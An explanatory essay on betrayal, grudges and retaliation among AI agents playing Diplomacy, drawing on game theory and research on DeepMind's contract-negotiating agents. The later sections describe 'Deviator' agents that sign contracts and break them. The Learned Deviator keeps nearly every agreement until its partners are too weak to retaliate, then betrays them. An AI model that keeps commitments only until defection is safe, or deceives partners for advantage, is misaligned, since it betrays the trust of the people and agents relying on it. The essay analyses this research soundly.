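# Betrayal, grudges and trust repair among AI agents playing Diplomacy

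## What is Diplomacy, and why do its alliances break?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959, and people now play it in person, by mail and online. Each player commands one great power: Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Chance only decides who plays which country. After that, the outcome depends on where players send their armies and fleets and whom they persuade to help them, and no agreement they make is binding.

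AI researchers took an interest in Diplomacy largely because it rewards cooperation among rivals. AI's earlier successes were in chess, Go and poker, which are purely adversarial, so talking to an opponent doesn't help. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty as building trust in a setting that encourages players to trust no one.

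### The rules

*DipLLM* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning a language model for the game, describes a board of 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. After each Fall turn, a power keeps exactly as many units (armies and fleets) as it owns centers. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves twelve neutral. A player who holds 18 centers at the end of a Fall turn wins.

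The current official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), divides each game year into a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Each turn opens with negotiation, which lasts half an hour in the first turn and 15 minutes in later ones. Players may say whatever they like. They can talk in twos and threes in another room, spread rumors, make threats or sign written treaties, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units. The players reveal their orders together, and the orders take effect simultaneously.

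A unit can hold, move to a neighboring province, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across water. Alliances depend on support orders. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so when one unit attacks another alone, the result is a standoff and the defender stays. A second unit, from the same player or a different one, can break the standoff by giving up its own move to support the attack.

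*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the rule with an English army in Belgium that wants to attack a German army in Ruhr. England has no other units nearby, but France has an army in Burgundy, which borders Ruhr, and promises to support the attack. Suppose that France also has an army in Picardy, next to Belgium, and that no other unit interferes. England orders the attack, and the result depends on the orders France actually wrote for its two armies.

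| France's orders | English attack on Ruhr | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burgundy supports Belgium to Ruhr | 2 against 1 | England takes Ruhr and the German army must retreat |
| Burgundy holds | 1 against 1 | Nobody moves |
| Burgundy moves to Belgium, with support from Picardy | 1 against 1 | The English attack fails, and France drives the English army out of Belgium |

England cannot tell these cases apart until the orders are revealed, when it is too late to change its own. Belgium is a supply center, so if France seizes it in a Fall turn, the capture counts at once, and the players add and remove units that winter without further discussion. Even if France is honest, England is exposed, because its army has left Belgium and two French armies are still next to the province, so England is trusting France for more than one turn.

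The rulebook illustrates blocked moves with an example in which Russia lies to Germany. Russia says its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. The German army in Berlin has orders to enter Prussia but cannot move, so the German fleet behind it cannot enter Berlin.

A promised support can also fail without betrayal. An attack on the supporting unit usually cancels its support, and a support order has no effect if it does not match the supported unit's actual move. Players can easily verify an attack once everyone has read out their orders. A mismatch is harder to judge, because a partner who wrote the wrong province by mistake and one who did it on purpose submit the same written order.

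### With talk and without it

The standard game, in which players negotiate freely, is called full press. In no press, which players also call Gunboat, they cannot communicate. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, point out that the two games are the same apart from the talking, because the next position depends only on the orders, and a player may give any legal order whatever was said before. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty for the sender and bind no one. They affect the game only if they change someone's orders.

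Players form alliances even in no-press games, where they cannot exchange messages. They signal through their moves, including by supporting another player's unit, which the rules allow without the recipient's consent. They also read hostility from moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a no-press game in which Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for this format, moved early into an Austrian home center, which players would often take as an act of war. The paper also quotes a player who still avoids the full opening that Diplodocus used as Germany, because it commits entirely to one alliance and feels "uncomfortably committal". A player can therefore depend on an ally, and suffer for it, without either of them sending a message. Full press also lets players make explicit promises, so a betrayal can be plainer.

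### Why break an agreement, and why keep one

Only one power can hold 18 of the 34 centers. A player who starts with three needs fifteen more to win. Only twelve are neutral, so even a player who captured all of them would have to take three from other players. In practice, several powers split the neutral centers, so a winner must take far more than three from rivals. At some point the nearest available centers are likely to belong to an ally. In the rules' opening description of play, Renegade Game Studios writes that a player needs others to survive but must "eventually stand alone" to win.

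Alliances also make betrayal easier. Much of an ally's value is that a player can leave their shared border unguarded and use more units elsewhere, but this also leaves the player open to attack by that ally. The longer two allies have relied on each other, the more either may gain from a surprise attack.

The option of sharing the result weakens the temptation to betray an ally. The survivors can agree to a draw, and Niculae and colleagues note that allies often settle for a joint victory, though it carries less prestige than a solo one. The value of a solo win over a draw therefore affects how long an alliance can last, and that value depends partly on what the player or the agent's designer cares about.

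The prospect of retaliation on later turns is the main restraint on betrayal. A victim is rarely eliminated at once, so it can usually turn its remaining units on the betrayer or offer to help the betrayer's other enemies. The influence of these expected encounters on a player's present choice is called the shadow of the future, and it weakens toward the end of a game. Some games end on an agreed turn and either go to whoever has the most supply centers or score every player by their centers. In such games, no one can punish an attack made on the last turn, so a player who expects their ally to attack then has a reason to attack one turn earlier.

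Every player sees the orders, so a power that attacks its ally also shows the others that it may be an unreliable ally. But most promises are made in private, so other players learn about attacks much more reliably than about lies. If France moves into Belgium, they see the move but don't know what France had told England. England is best placed to tell them, but it now has a reason to exaggerate.

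Players who meet regularly, as at a club, may develop reputations because they remember who kept their word in earlier games. Some online formats prevent this. In the webDiplomacy league where Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agent, negotiation lasted five minutes a turn and games ended within two hours. Players could not see one another's usernames, so someone betrayed in one game could not recognize the betrayer in the next. Honesty and revenge could still help a player in that league, but only within the same game.

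### How often human alliances break

The best human baseline comes from Niculae and colleagues, who studied 249 finished games from two online platforms, in which players exchanged about 145,000 messages. A season (one Spring or Fall turn) took nine days on average.

They defined relationships by what players did on the board. Supporting another player's unit counted as an act of friendship, and a series of such acts made a friendship. Invading that player's territory or supporting one of their enemies counted as an act of hostility. They left out ambiguous cases, such as two players moving into the same empty province, because allies sometimes do that deliberately to keep it empty. They counted a betrayal only when a friendship included at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support spanning at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons, and then ended in at least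 two hostile acts. The betrayer was whoever committed the first hostile act.

A friendship two seasons old had a 35% probability of ending, while pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons had a 23% probability of betrayal.

Each of these numbers is the chance that a friendship breaks once it has lasted a given length of time, not the share of all alliances that end in betrayal. Niculae and colleagues do not state whether they looked ahead to the next season or to the end of the game, so the 35% can't be compounded into a survival curve. The figure must also rest on the looser definition of friendship, since two seasons are too few to meet the strict one. The study counts hostile moves without checking promises, so it would count a player who openly ended an alliance and then attacked as a betrayer, but not one who promised support and quietly held.

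I would be wary, in particular, of reading the drop from 35% to 23% as growing loyalty.

 

Allies whose interests clashed early had often fallen out long before a tenth season, and the remaining pairs probably included many for whom an attack had never looked profitable. Betrayal would therefore become less common as alliances aged even if both players reconsidered the alliance every turn purely out of self-interest, though real attachment would produce the same drop.

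Hostile pairs rarely became friends, and friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile. A conflict two seasons old had a 7% chance of resolving, compared with 5% for one that had lasted more than ten seasons. These figures cover all warring pairs, many of which may never have been allies, so they are at best a rough guide to how often people make up after a betrayal.

The study's definition of betrayal more or less guaranteed that victims were surprised, since a player who expected an attack would not have kept offering support. Niculae and colleagues therefore looked for warning signs in the players' messages. They compared each friendship that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length at a similar stage of the game. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than their counterparts in lasting friendships, used fewer planning words than their victims, and became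 less polite as the betrayal approached. But a statistical model using such cues could tell the two kinds of friendship apart only 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance.

### The agents

Three kinds of AI agent have since played Diplomacy in ways that are relevant to betrayal. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that negotiate by proposing formal contracts, which restrict what both sides may do on the next turn. The contracts are binding in some experiments, but in others an agent can break one it has signed and risk punishment from its peers.

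CICERO, Meta's agent for full press, negotiates with people in ordinary English and bases its messages on moves that a separate planning system chooses. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 anonymous league games in 2022, where it scored 25.8% on average and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%.

General-purpose language models with no special training for Diplomacy can play it through a harness, the software that turns the board into text, prompts the model and submits its orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that works even with fairly small models. In June 2025, the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest in which 18 general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, played one another seven at a time.

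## What would distinguish a grudge from a calculation?

When a Diplomacy player attacks an ally and the ally strikes back, the victim may be set on punishing the betrayer even if doing so weakens its own position, or attacking the betrayer may simply be its best move. The orders can look identical in both cases. An economic theory that treats emotions as commitment devices helps to distinguish a grudge from a calculation, because it implies that an angry player will sometimes do things that a calculating one would not.

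### Threats and promises that are hard to believe

The theory grew out of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) asks how anyone can deter an attack by threatening something that would hurt both sides. Once the attack has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only adds to the victim's losses. An attacker who sees this will ignore the threat. Schelling's answer was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Someone who has visibly given up the option of backing down is believable, and if the attacker believes the threat, the attack never comes and the threat never has to be carried out.

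Schelling listed several ways to make such a threat believable. A person can stake their reputation on carrying it out, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. They could also pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to themselves, but he thought this option was probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

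In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) reserves "threat" for something the speaker would prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he calls it a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat. Much of the retaliation in Diplomacy is something a player would want to do anyway. If France takes Belgium from England and leaves it weakly defended, England will want it back whether or not it is angry. Retaliation is harder to explain as a calculation if England sends its last fleet against France while Russia is about to land in Edinburgh.

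Promises have the same problem in reverse. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and she would gladly swear not to inform on him, but nothing would hold her to that promise once she was free. A Diplomacy player who asks an ally to leave their shared border unguarded is in the prisoner's position, even if the player's promise not to attack is sincere.

### How emotions could solve the problem

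Two other economists proposed that emotions can bind people to a course of action. Hirshleifer put the idea in the title of *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1984), and Robert Frank developed it at length. Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) uses blushing as an example. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone looking for a trustworthy partner will prefer a known blusher. In Frank's model, people acquire tastes because those tastes bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive.

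His 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, applies this to guilt and anger. Collins (2012) summarizes the argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt can keep a person from cheating even when they would gain from it, and anger can drive a person to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Others therefore have reason to believe the promises of someone prone to guilt and the threats of someone prone to anger. Loyalty works much like guilt, but it is felt toward a particular person, and an ally can rely on it even without a promise.

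*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) separates passions, which respond to what someone has just done, from affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will toward a particular person. Anger at a surprise attack is a passion. A grudge is closer to an affection, because it continues whatever its target does next. An agent could therefore show something like anger without bearing a grudge if it hit back hard but stopped as soon as the other player behaved.

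Experiments with people give the theory some support. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found evidence consistent with people living up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, studied anger in games with a single message before play, where one player can exploit another's investment and the victim can pay to punish. They hypothesized that people who end up with less than they expected become angry out of frustration, and will give up money to punish whoever disappointed them. A promise raises expectations, so breaking it should provoke more punishment, and their results fit this account. *Credible Threats* (2025) argues that threats also interact with beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none.

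If this carried over to Diplomacy, a player who broke a promise of peace would face a harsher response than one who did the same damage without promising anything. A calculating victim would treat the two attackers differently only if the broken promise changed what it expected them to do next.

### What a vengeful reputation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a desire for revenge can benefit the player who has it. A and B are allies with one exchange left in the game. A decides whether to attack, then B sees the result and submits a last set of orders. If A attacks, A gains 3 points and B loses 4. If B retaliates, A loses 5 and B loses another 2, because B's units could have been more useful elsewhere.

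| What happens | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks and B lets it go | 3 | −4 |
| A attacks and B retaliates | 3 − 5 = −2 | −4 − 2 = −6 |

If A attacks, a calculating B lets it go, because retaliating would leave B on −6 instead of −4. A expects this and attacks, because it then finishes on 3 instead of 0. If A knows that B is vengeful, it expects an attack to leave it on −2, so it keeps the peace and both finish on 0. B ends up 4 points better off because it was willing to retaliate at a loss, though it never had to.

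B's anger only has to make letting the betrayal go feel bad enough to outweigh the 2 points B would lose by retaliating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treats commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to backing down, and shows that a limited penalty works if it is large enough. If B would lose 10 points by retaliating, the same anger might not be enough, and A could attack safely.

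The protection depends entirely on what A believes. If A assigns probability *p* to B being vengeful, it expects 3 − 5*p* from attacking, so it holds back only if *p* is above 60%. If A mistakes a vengeful B for a calculating one and attacks, B retaliates and ends on −6, whereas a calculating B would end on −4. Suppose that A recognizes vengeful players a fraction *q* of the time and attacks everyone else. A vengeful player then averages −6(1 − *q*), which is better than −4 only if *q* is above one third.

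People can show anger in their faces. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews the research on smiles and scowls as credible messages. Agents that exchange only text have nothing comparable. A language model can write that it never forgives a betrayal whether or not it has that disposition, so the other players have to judge mainly by what they have seen it do.

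A vengeful player needs more than to be recognized. Hirshleifer's 1993 paper considers a reactive player, related to tit-for-tat, which answers each move in kind, and finds that it loses out to rational, selfish players in evolutionary competition unless it can detect them often enough. The example also assumes that A doesn't retaliate when punished. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that anger also leads punished people to strike back, and that punishment deterred effectively only when people also felt emotions such as guilt. Two vengeful players without guilt might ruin each other while a third took their centers.

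There is also a dispute about whether the theory is coherent. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's account is a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can adopt a policy of cooperating with others who do the same and keep to it even when cheating would gain it more. The paper regards the criticism of that idea as devastating. One obvious difficulty is that an agent free to choose again each turn has no reason to keep a policy that now loses it points. A defender of Frank could reply that an angry B hasn't adopted a policy, because anger has made it prefer revenge to the 2 points.

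If the pleasure of revenge is part of the payoff, any revenge counts as calculation. Comparing grudge and calculation as explanations therefore requires measuring payoffs in supply centers, survival and the final result. Hirshleifer takes a similar approach to evolution, where an emotional player must gain materially and not only feel better.

### When retaliation pays without anger

A calculating player also retaliates if it expects enough later encounters. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling notes that someone who will keep dealing with the same opponent can justify carrying out a threat because doing so makes later threats more believable.

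Let the exchange above repeat, so that A gets a new chance to attack in each round. Suppose that A leaves B alone as long as B has answered every attack, but attacks in every round once B has let one pass. The discount factor, δ, is the weight B gives to the next round compared with this one. In Diplomacy it largely reflects the chance that both players will still be alive and within reach of each other. Retaliating costs B 2 now, while letting the attack pass costs it 4 in every later round. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile if

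2 ≤ 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 1/3.

If B loses *c* points by retaliating instead of 2, the condition becomes δ ≥ *c* / (*c* + 4), so a loss of 12 points requires a discount factor of at least 0.75. Retaliation is easier to justify when there is an audience. If a second neighbor would also start attacking B if B looked weak, 8 points are at stake in each later round, and δ only has to reach 0.2 when retaliating loses B 2 points.

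Calculation can look like loyalty in the same way. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each side values its future dealings above the gain from cheating now. Suppose that the alliance is worth 1 point a round to A, and that attacking would end it for good but bring no other punishment. A then keeps its word as long as its discount factor δ is at least 0.75, the point at which δ / (1 − δ) reaches 3. Such a player could be a model ally for most of the game and attack as soon as the end was near.

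When the future is long and B loses little by retaliating, a calculating B and a vengeful B act the same way, and A is wise to leave both alone. They act differently once δ falls below 1/3, or once retaliating loses B more than the future gains it protects. An observer who sees only the early years of a game can rarely tell which B is playing.

A known final round tempts allies to attack early, and it also undermines calculated retaliation. A will attack in the final round whatever B did before, so B gains nothing by retaliating one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Perfect reasoners who know exactly when the game ends, and know each other to be calculating, would therefore never accept a loss to retaliate.

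Real players are less certain of each other, which can make retaliation worthwhile even for a calculating player. If A suspects that B may be vengeful, a calculating B can accept a loss of 2 to maintain that suspicion. With a single later encounter to protect, this is worthwhile if δ is at least one half and the retaliation raises A's suspicion above the 60% threshold. B will keep acting vengeful until it has no later encounters to protect, then stop.

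### Six tests

The two explanations give different predictions in six respects.

| Question about the agent | Opportunistic calculation | Emotional commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost:** does it retaliate when this damages its own position? | Only if later gains cover the cost | Yes, up to some limit |
| **No future:** does it retaliate when no later encounters remain? | Not if retaliation costs anything | Yes |
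| **Changed board:** does its hostility outlast its usefulness? | No | Yes, if it bears grudges |
| **Target:** does it go after the betrayer or the most threatening player? | The most threatening player, unless making an example of the betrayer pays | The betrayer |
| **Foreseeability:** could others have expected the retaliation? | Only where they could see that it would pay | Yes, even where it would not pay |
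| **Forgiveness:** must the offender bear a cost first? | Only if this makes the offender safer to deal with | Yes, because of the harm done |

As the commitment theory predicts, people often act on anger even when it loses them money and they can expect no future benefit. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports experiments based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the standard game, 60–70% of responders rejected unfair offers. When rejecting cost only the responder, 30–40% still did so. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so these responders were giving up money without punishing anyone or teaching anyone a lesson. The higher rate in the standard game suggests that many other people do care whether their anger has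 an effect.

For either test to work in Diplomacy, the agent must give something up to retaliate. A player who is about to be eliminated loses nothing by attacking the betrayer with its last army, so a calculating player might do that or anything else. In a game that ends on an agreed turn, an attack on the betrayer in that turn is informative if the agent knows the game is ending and could have used the same units to take or save a center elsewhere.

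A more serious complication is that bad play can look like a grudge. An agent that wrecks its own position while attacking its betrayer may have misread the map, as weak players often do. Researchers can check this by comparing how the agent treats neighbors who never betrayed it. If it attacks them just as poorly, the betrayal probably has little to do with the attack on the betrayer.

Suppose France attacks England in 1903, and by 1908 France has two centers left while Germany has fifteen. England now needs French help to stop Germany. A calculating England would work with France, however bitter their earlier messages. If England instead kept attacking France and let Germany win, that would be about as clear a grudge as the game allows. Making peace wouldn't rule out that England was angry in 1903, because a passion in Hirshleifer's sense can end when the other side's conduct changes.

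The choice of target is harder to interpret. A betrayer has usually just moved units next to its victim, so it is often the greatest threat, and self-defense and revenge then lead to the same orders. The test needs a position in which another player is more dangerous. Even then, a calculating victim may attack the betrayer to deter others from betraying it, so researchers also have to check whether enough of the game remains to make that worthwhile.

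Retaliation can work as a commitment only if it is foreseeable. Schelling describes binding oneself as a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Rage that no one could have expected may be real, but in the example it leaves B on −6 and deters nobody. An agent's earlier conduct is probably the best evidence of whether others could have foreseen its retaliation. If it has already punished one betrayer at a visible loss to itself, other players have some reason to expect the same treatment.

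Schelling also described what happens when a threat fails to deter. Carrying it out would hurt both sides, so both would like to undo the threat, but the threatener would lose its reputation if it simply ignored it. One way out is for B to forgive A in exchange for compensation. Suppose B accepts *x* points from A instead of retaliating, so that A ends on 3 − *x* and B on −4 + *x*. If *x* is above 3, A does worse than if it had kept the peace, so it still has no incentive to betray B. A should agree to any *x* below 5, because retaliation would take 5 points from it. If *x* is 4, A ends on −1 and B on 0, and both do better than if B had retaliated. If B accepts an apology without compensation, A keeps its full 3 points and has a reason to attack again.

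A calculating victim may also ask for a sacrifice, so what it asks for matters. If France pulls its armies back from the English border, England is safer but hasn't been compensated for the harm. Handing over a distant center while leaving the armies in place compensates England but doesn't make it much safer. A calculating England should care mostly about the armies. It might also follow Schelling's advice to build trust by dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side risks much at any step. An England that refused a safe and profitable alliance until France had given something back would look more like the player in Frank's theory.

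### A punishing rule without feelings

The main objection to these tests is that a simple program could pass several of them, and nobody would say it was angry. Take the rule "attack anyone who has attacked you until the game ends". An agent following it would retaliate against its betrayer even at a loss, on the final turn, and long after the board had changed. Anyone who knew the rule could predict this. With "or until they return a center" added to the rule, the agent would pass the forgiveness test too. DeepMind has already built punishment into some of its own Diplomacy agents.

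The objection is correct about feelings, but the experiments test only whether an agent's retaliation serves the function that Hirshleifer and Frank assign to anger, which is to make the agent carry out a threat even when it no longer benefits from doing so. Schelling's examples include devices that feel nothing, such as the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because no threat can make them open it early. Whether anything like anger occurs inside a language model is a separate question that requires evidence about the model's internal states.

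An agent is opportunistic, in the sense used here, if it can stop punishing on the turn when punishment no longer benefits it, and does so. It isn't opportunistic merely because its designer calculated that a punishing rule would win games.

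## Does punishing broken agreements pay in Diplomacy?

Kramár and colleagues built a punishing rule of this kind into Diplomacy agents and counted how often those agents won. The agents negotiate without language, by offering one another formal contracts about the next turn's orders, so a program can check whether each agent kept its contracts.

### How the agents agree on a contract

The team started with an agent that DeepMind had trained for no-press games. That agent learned to imitate human players, then improved through reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting toward whatever won. It uses two neural networks. The policy network gives the probability of each set of orders a player might submit in a given position, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning.

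A single turn allows at least 10²¹ combinations of orders, too many for the agent to examine. It instead uses Sampled Best Responses, a shortcut from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy* (2020). It draws some candidate orders for itself from the policy network, along with many guesses at what the other six players will do. It then works out the resulting positions and picks the candidate with the best average chance of winning.

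For example, a contract might forbid one player's army in Ruhr from entering Burgundy and require the other player's unit in Brest to move to Gascony. To estimate a contract's value, an agent simulates the next turn with both signatories choosing only orders that the contract permits. The team tested two ways of negotiating.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is one turn of peace. A player breaks the peace by moving into a province the other occupies, by entering or holding a supply center the other owns, or by helping any unit to do so. Each agent simulates the turn with and without peace, and offers peace to a neighbor if peace improves its chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both players offer it, and an agent can be at peace with several neighbors at once.

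In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each agent can offer one contract to each rival, then selects a single contract from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they both select the same contract. An agent that offers a contract that mostly favors itself therefore tends to lose its partner to a rival with a better offer.

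Agents in this protocol rank contracts by the Nash bargaining score, which comes from game theory. The score multiplies the two players' gains over what each would expect without a deal:

score = (*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the players' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. The score is zero if either player would gain nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that England has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and France has 20%, and that England is considering three contracts.

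| Contract | England's chance | France's chance | Score | Score if France could get 23% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 21% | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 |
| B | 14% | 24% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| C | 12% | 27% | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

England prefers A, but France has little reason to accept it. B has the highest score even though its combined gain is slightly smaller than that of A or C, because multiplying the gains favors an even split.

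The last column shows the case where France could raise its chance to 23% by dealing with Germany instead. France would then have more to lose by accepting England's offer, so England should propose C. The agents account for this by simulating several rounds of bargaining among all seven players and raising each player's no-deal figure when it has a good alternative partner.

Contracts helped a great deal when they were binding. The team ran 10,000 games with each possible mix of negotiating and silent agents, from one negotiator among the seven players to six. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that fixed every order. Both kinds of agent used the same networks to choose their moves, so the advantage came from the deals.

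### Agents that break their contracts

The team then let some agents break the contracts they signed. A Simple Deviator signs whatever an honest negotiator would sign, then chooses its orders as if no contract existed. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will obey the contract, compares its own best orders with and without a violation, and breaks the contract whenever the violation looks even slightly better.

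Both did better than honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often. This is unsurprising because honest negotiators in these games kept signing contracts with agents that had already cheated them.

The Conditional Deviator simulates only one turn and relies on the value network to evaluate what follows. DeepMind trained that network on games without contracts and did not update it, so it could not have learned that breaking a contract might provoke retaliation. As a result, the prospect of retaliation in later turns does not restrain the Conditional Deviator.

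### Two ways of responding

The team gave agents one of two responses to a broken contract. Only the agent whose contract was broken responds, and its response lasts until the end of the game. The other agents keep dealing with the violator.

A Binary Negotiator refuses all further contracts with the violator but otherwise plays as before. A Sanctioning Agent changes what it is trying to achieve. Until the violation, it picks the orders that give it the best chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. Afterward it picks the orders that maximize

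*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ,

where *V*ⱼ is the violator's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. With α at zero the agent never punishes, and with a very large α it would ruin itself to stop the violator from winning. The team set α to 1, so the agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance to take more than one point from the violator. If several players have cheated it, it subtracts all their chances.

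Suppose France has broken a contract with England, and England has three options. The numbers are again invented.

| England's orders | England's chance | France's chance | England's minus France's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a German center | 12% | 20% | −8 |
| Attack France and guard the coast | 10% | 12% | −2 |
| Attack France with everything | 2% | 8% | −6 |

If England cared only about winning, it would take the German center. With α at 1, it instead attacks France and guards the coast, giving up 2 points to take 8 from France. It rejects the all-out attack, which would take another 4 points from France but make England lose another 8.

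Refusing contracts helped, and active punishment helped more. The results for every pairing are below.

| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest negotiators and silent agents | Negotiators win up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts, or 2.49 times with full contracts |
| Conditional Deviators and honest negotiators | Deviators win two or three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators and Binary Negotiators | Binary Negotiators win more often in some mixtures; Deviators keep a much smaller lead where Binary Negotiators are few |
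| Conditional Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Sanctioning Agents win much more often when they are the majority |
| One Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents | The Deviator wins 1.7% more often with peace contracts, or 1.0% with full contracts |

The effect of punishment depends on how many players are Sanctioning Agents, because each victim acts alone. A Conditional Deviator surrounded by Sanctioning Agents soon cheats several of them, and each then tries to weaken it. When most players are Deviators, a lone Sanctioning Agent may have many violators to punish and nobody to help it.

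### What happened when violators learned to wait

A Conditional Deviator will break a contract early in the game for a tiny gain, which makes it an easy opponent for a punishing agent. The team therefore designed the Learned Deviator in the table, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a violation is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

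The measure of retaliation is based on the strongest player with whom the Deviator has a contract. It is the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all players other than the partner and the Deviator. The measure is low when the partner is weak, but it can also be low when the partner is very strong. If the Deviator has a 50% chance of winning, its partner has 45% and the others share 5%, the measure is 5%. In a two-way race like this, the partner already has good reason to attack the Deviator, so breaking the contract won't make it much more hostile. In Schelling's terms, the partner can warn of attacks it would make anyway, but it can threaten little beyond them.

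The team searched for the best pair of thresholds by running more than 40,000 games at each setting, always with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. At the best settings, the Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its full contracts, and won only slightly more often than its opponents.

If the seven players share all the wins, an advantage of 1.7% means the Deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. Chance could produce a gap that small in 40,000 games, and the team picked the best of many settings, so the real advantage may be smaller.

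The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the few games in which it broke a contract. This win rate is a poor measure of how much breaking the contract helped, because the Deviator waited for positions in which its partners were weak or it faced only one serious rival. It was probably already well ahead in many of those games.

With peace contracts, the Deviator first broke an agreement on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. With full contracts, it did so on turn 93 of 110. The other players therefore usually had 17 to 19 turns left to punish it, so it was not relying on a last-turn attack that nobody could answer. The Deviator waits until its victims can do little about a violation, which tends to happen late in a game, but its rule doesn't refer to the turn number.

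Kramár and colleagues point out that people sometimes play Diplomacy this way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal. They suggest the game itself may be the reason, since it rewards betraying someone who can't easily respond. They cite Niculae and colleagues on how people play, but that study's betrayal rates don't show how late in the game friendships broke.

The Learned Deviator kept nearly all its agreements, even though it decided whether to break them by calculating its own advantage. A high rate of kept agreements is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the agent would have gained by breaking some of them.

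### Does it pay to be the one who punishes?

Sanctioning Agents play exactly like honest negotiators until someone cheats them. Against an opponent that has learned to keep its contracts, they benefit from cooperation and almost never have to give anything up. The theory of commitment predicts this result.

However, punishing also hurts the punisher, and an agent surrounded by cheats has to do it often. The team also considered Sanctioning Agents that could break contracts or stop punishing, and found that a population of them is close to, but not quite in, equilibrium, because an agent could gain slightly by changing its behavior alone.

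Agents would probably be tempted to let others do the punishing. If a potential violator can't tell which players will retaliate, an agent that has stopped punishing still benefits from the deterrence the others provide. Agents that kept learning might therefore gradually give up punishment, until breaking contracts became advantageous again. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in their own account of the work, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, say that such incentives could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same players meet over several games, or adding a system of trust and reputation.

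So punishing pays for a group whose members all do it, while an individual member may do slightly better by stopping.

### A grudge fixed in advance

Bachrach and Kramár describe the Sanctioning Agent as "an opponent with a grudge". The description is fair by the earlier tests of how much an agent gives up to punish and how long it keeps punishing.

The punishing agent accepts a lower chance of winning, up to a limit set by α, in order to hurt the violator. It gains nothing later in the same game to make up for this loss, because punishment cannot reform either kind of violator. A Conditional Deviator ignores having been punished, and a Learned Deviator never goes back to keeping its contracts after its first violation. Punishment deters only because the team tuned the Learned Deviator over many games against opponents that always punish. The punishing agent continues through the last turn,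 even when it has nothing left to protect, but it starts the next game with no memory of who cheated it.

The agent's formula targets the violator rather than the most dangerous player, but the agent's hostility shrinks as the violator gets weaker, because the violator can't lose more than its whole chance of winning. Take the earlier case in which France betrays England and is later reduced to two centers while Germany has fifteen. If France has a 1% chance of winning, England will give up less than one percentage point of its own chance to hurt France, and will direct most of its effort against Germany, much as a calculating player would. But England would still refuse to deal with France. According to Kramár and colleagues, a victim of either type never again reaches an agreement with the violator in that game. England and France therefore couldn't sign the contract that might stop Germany,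 whatever France did.

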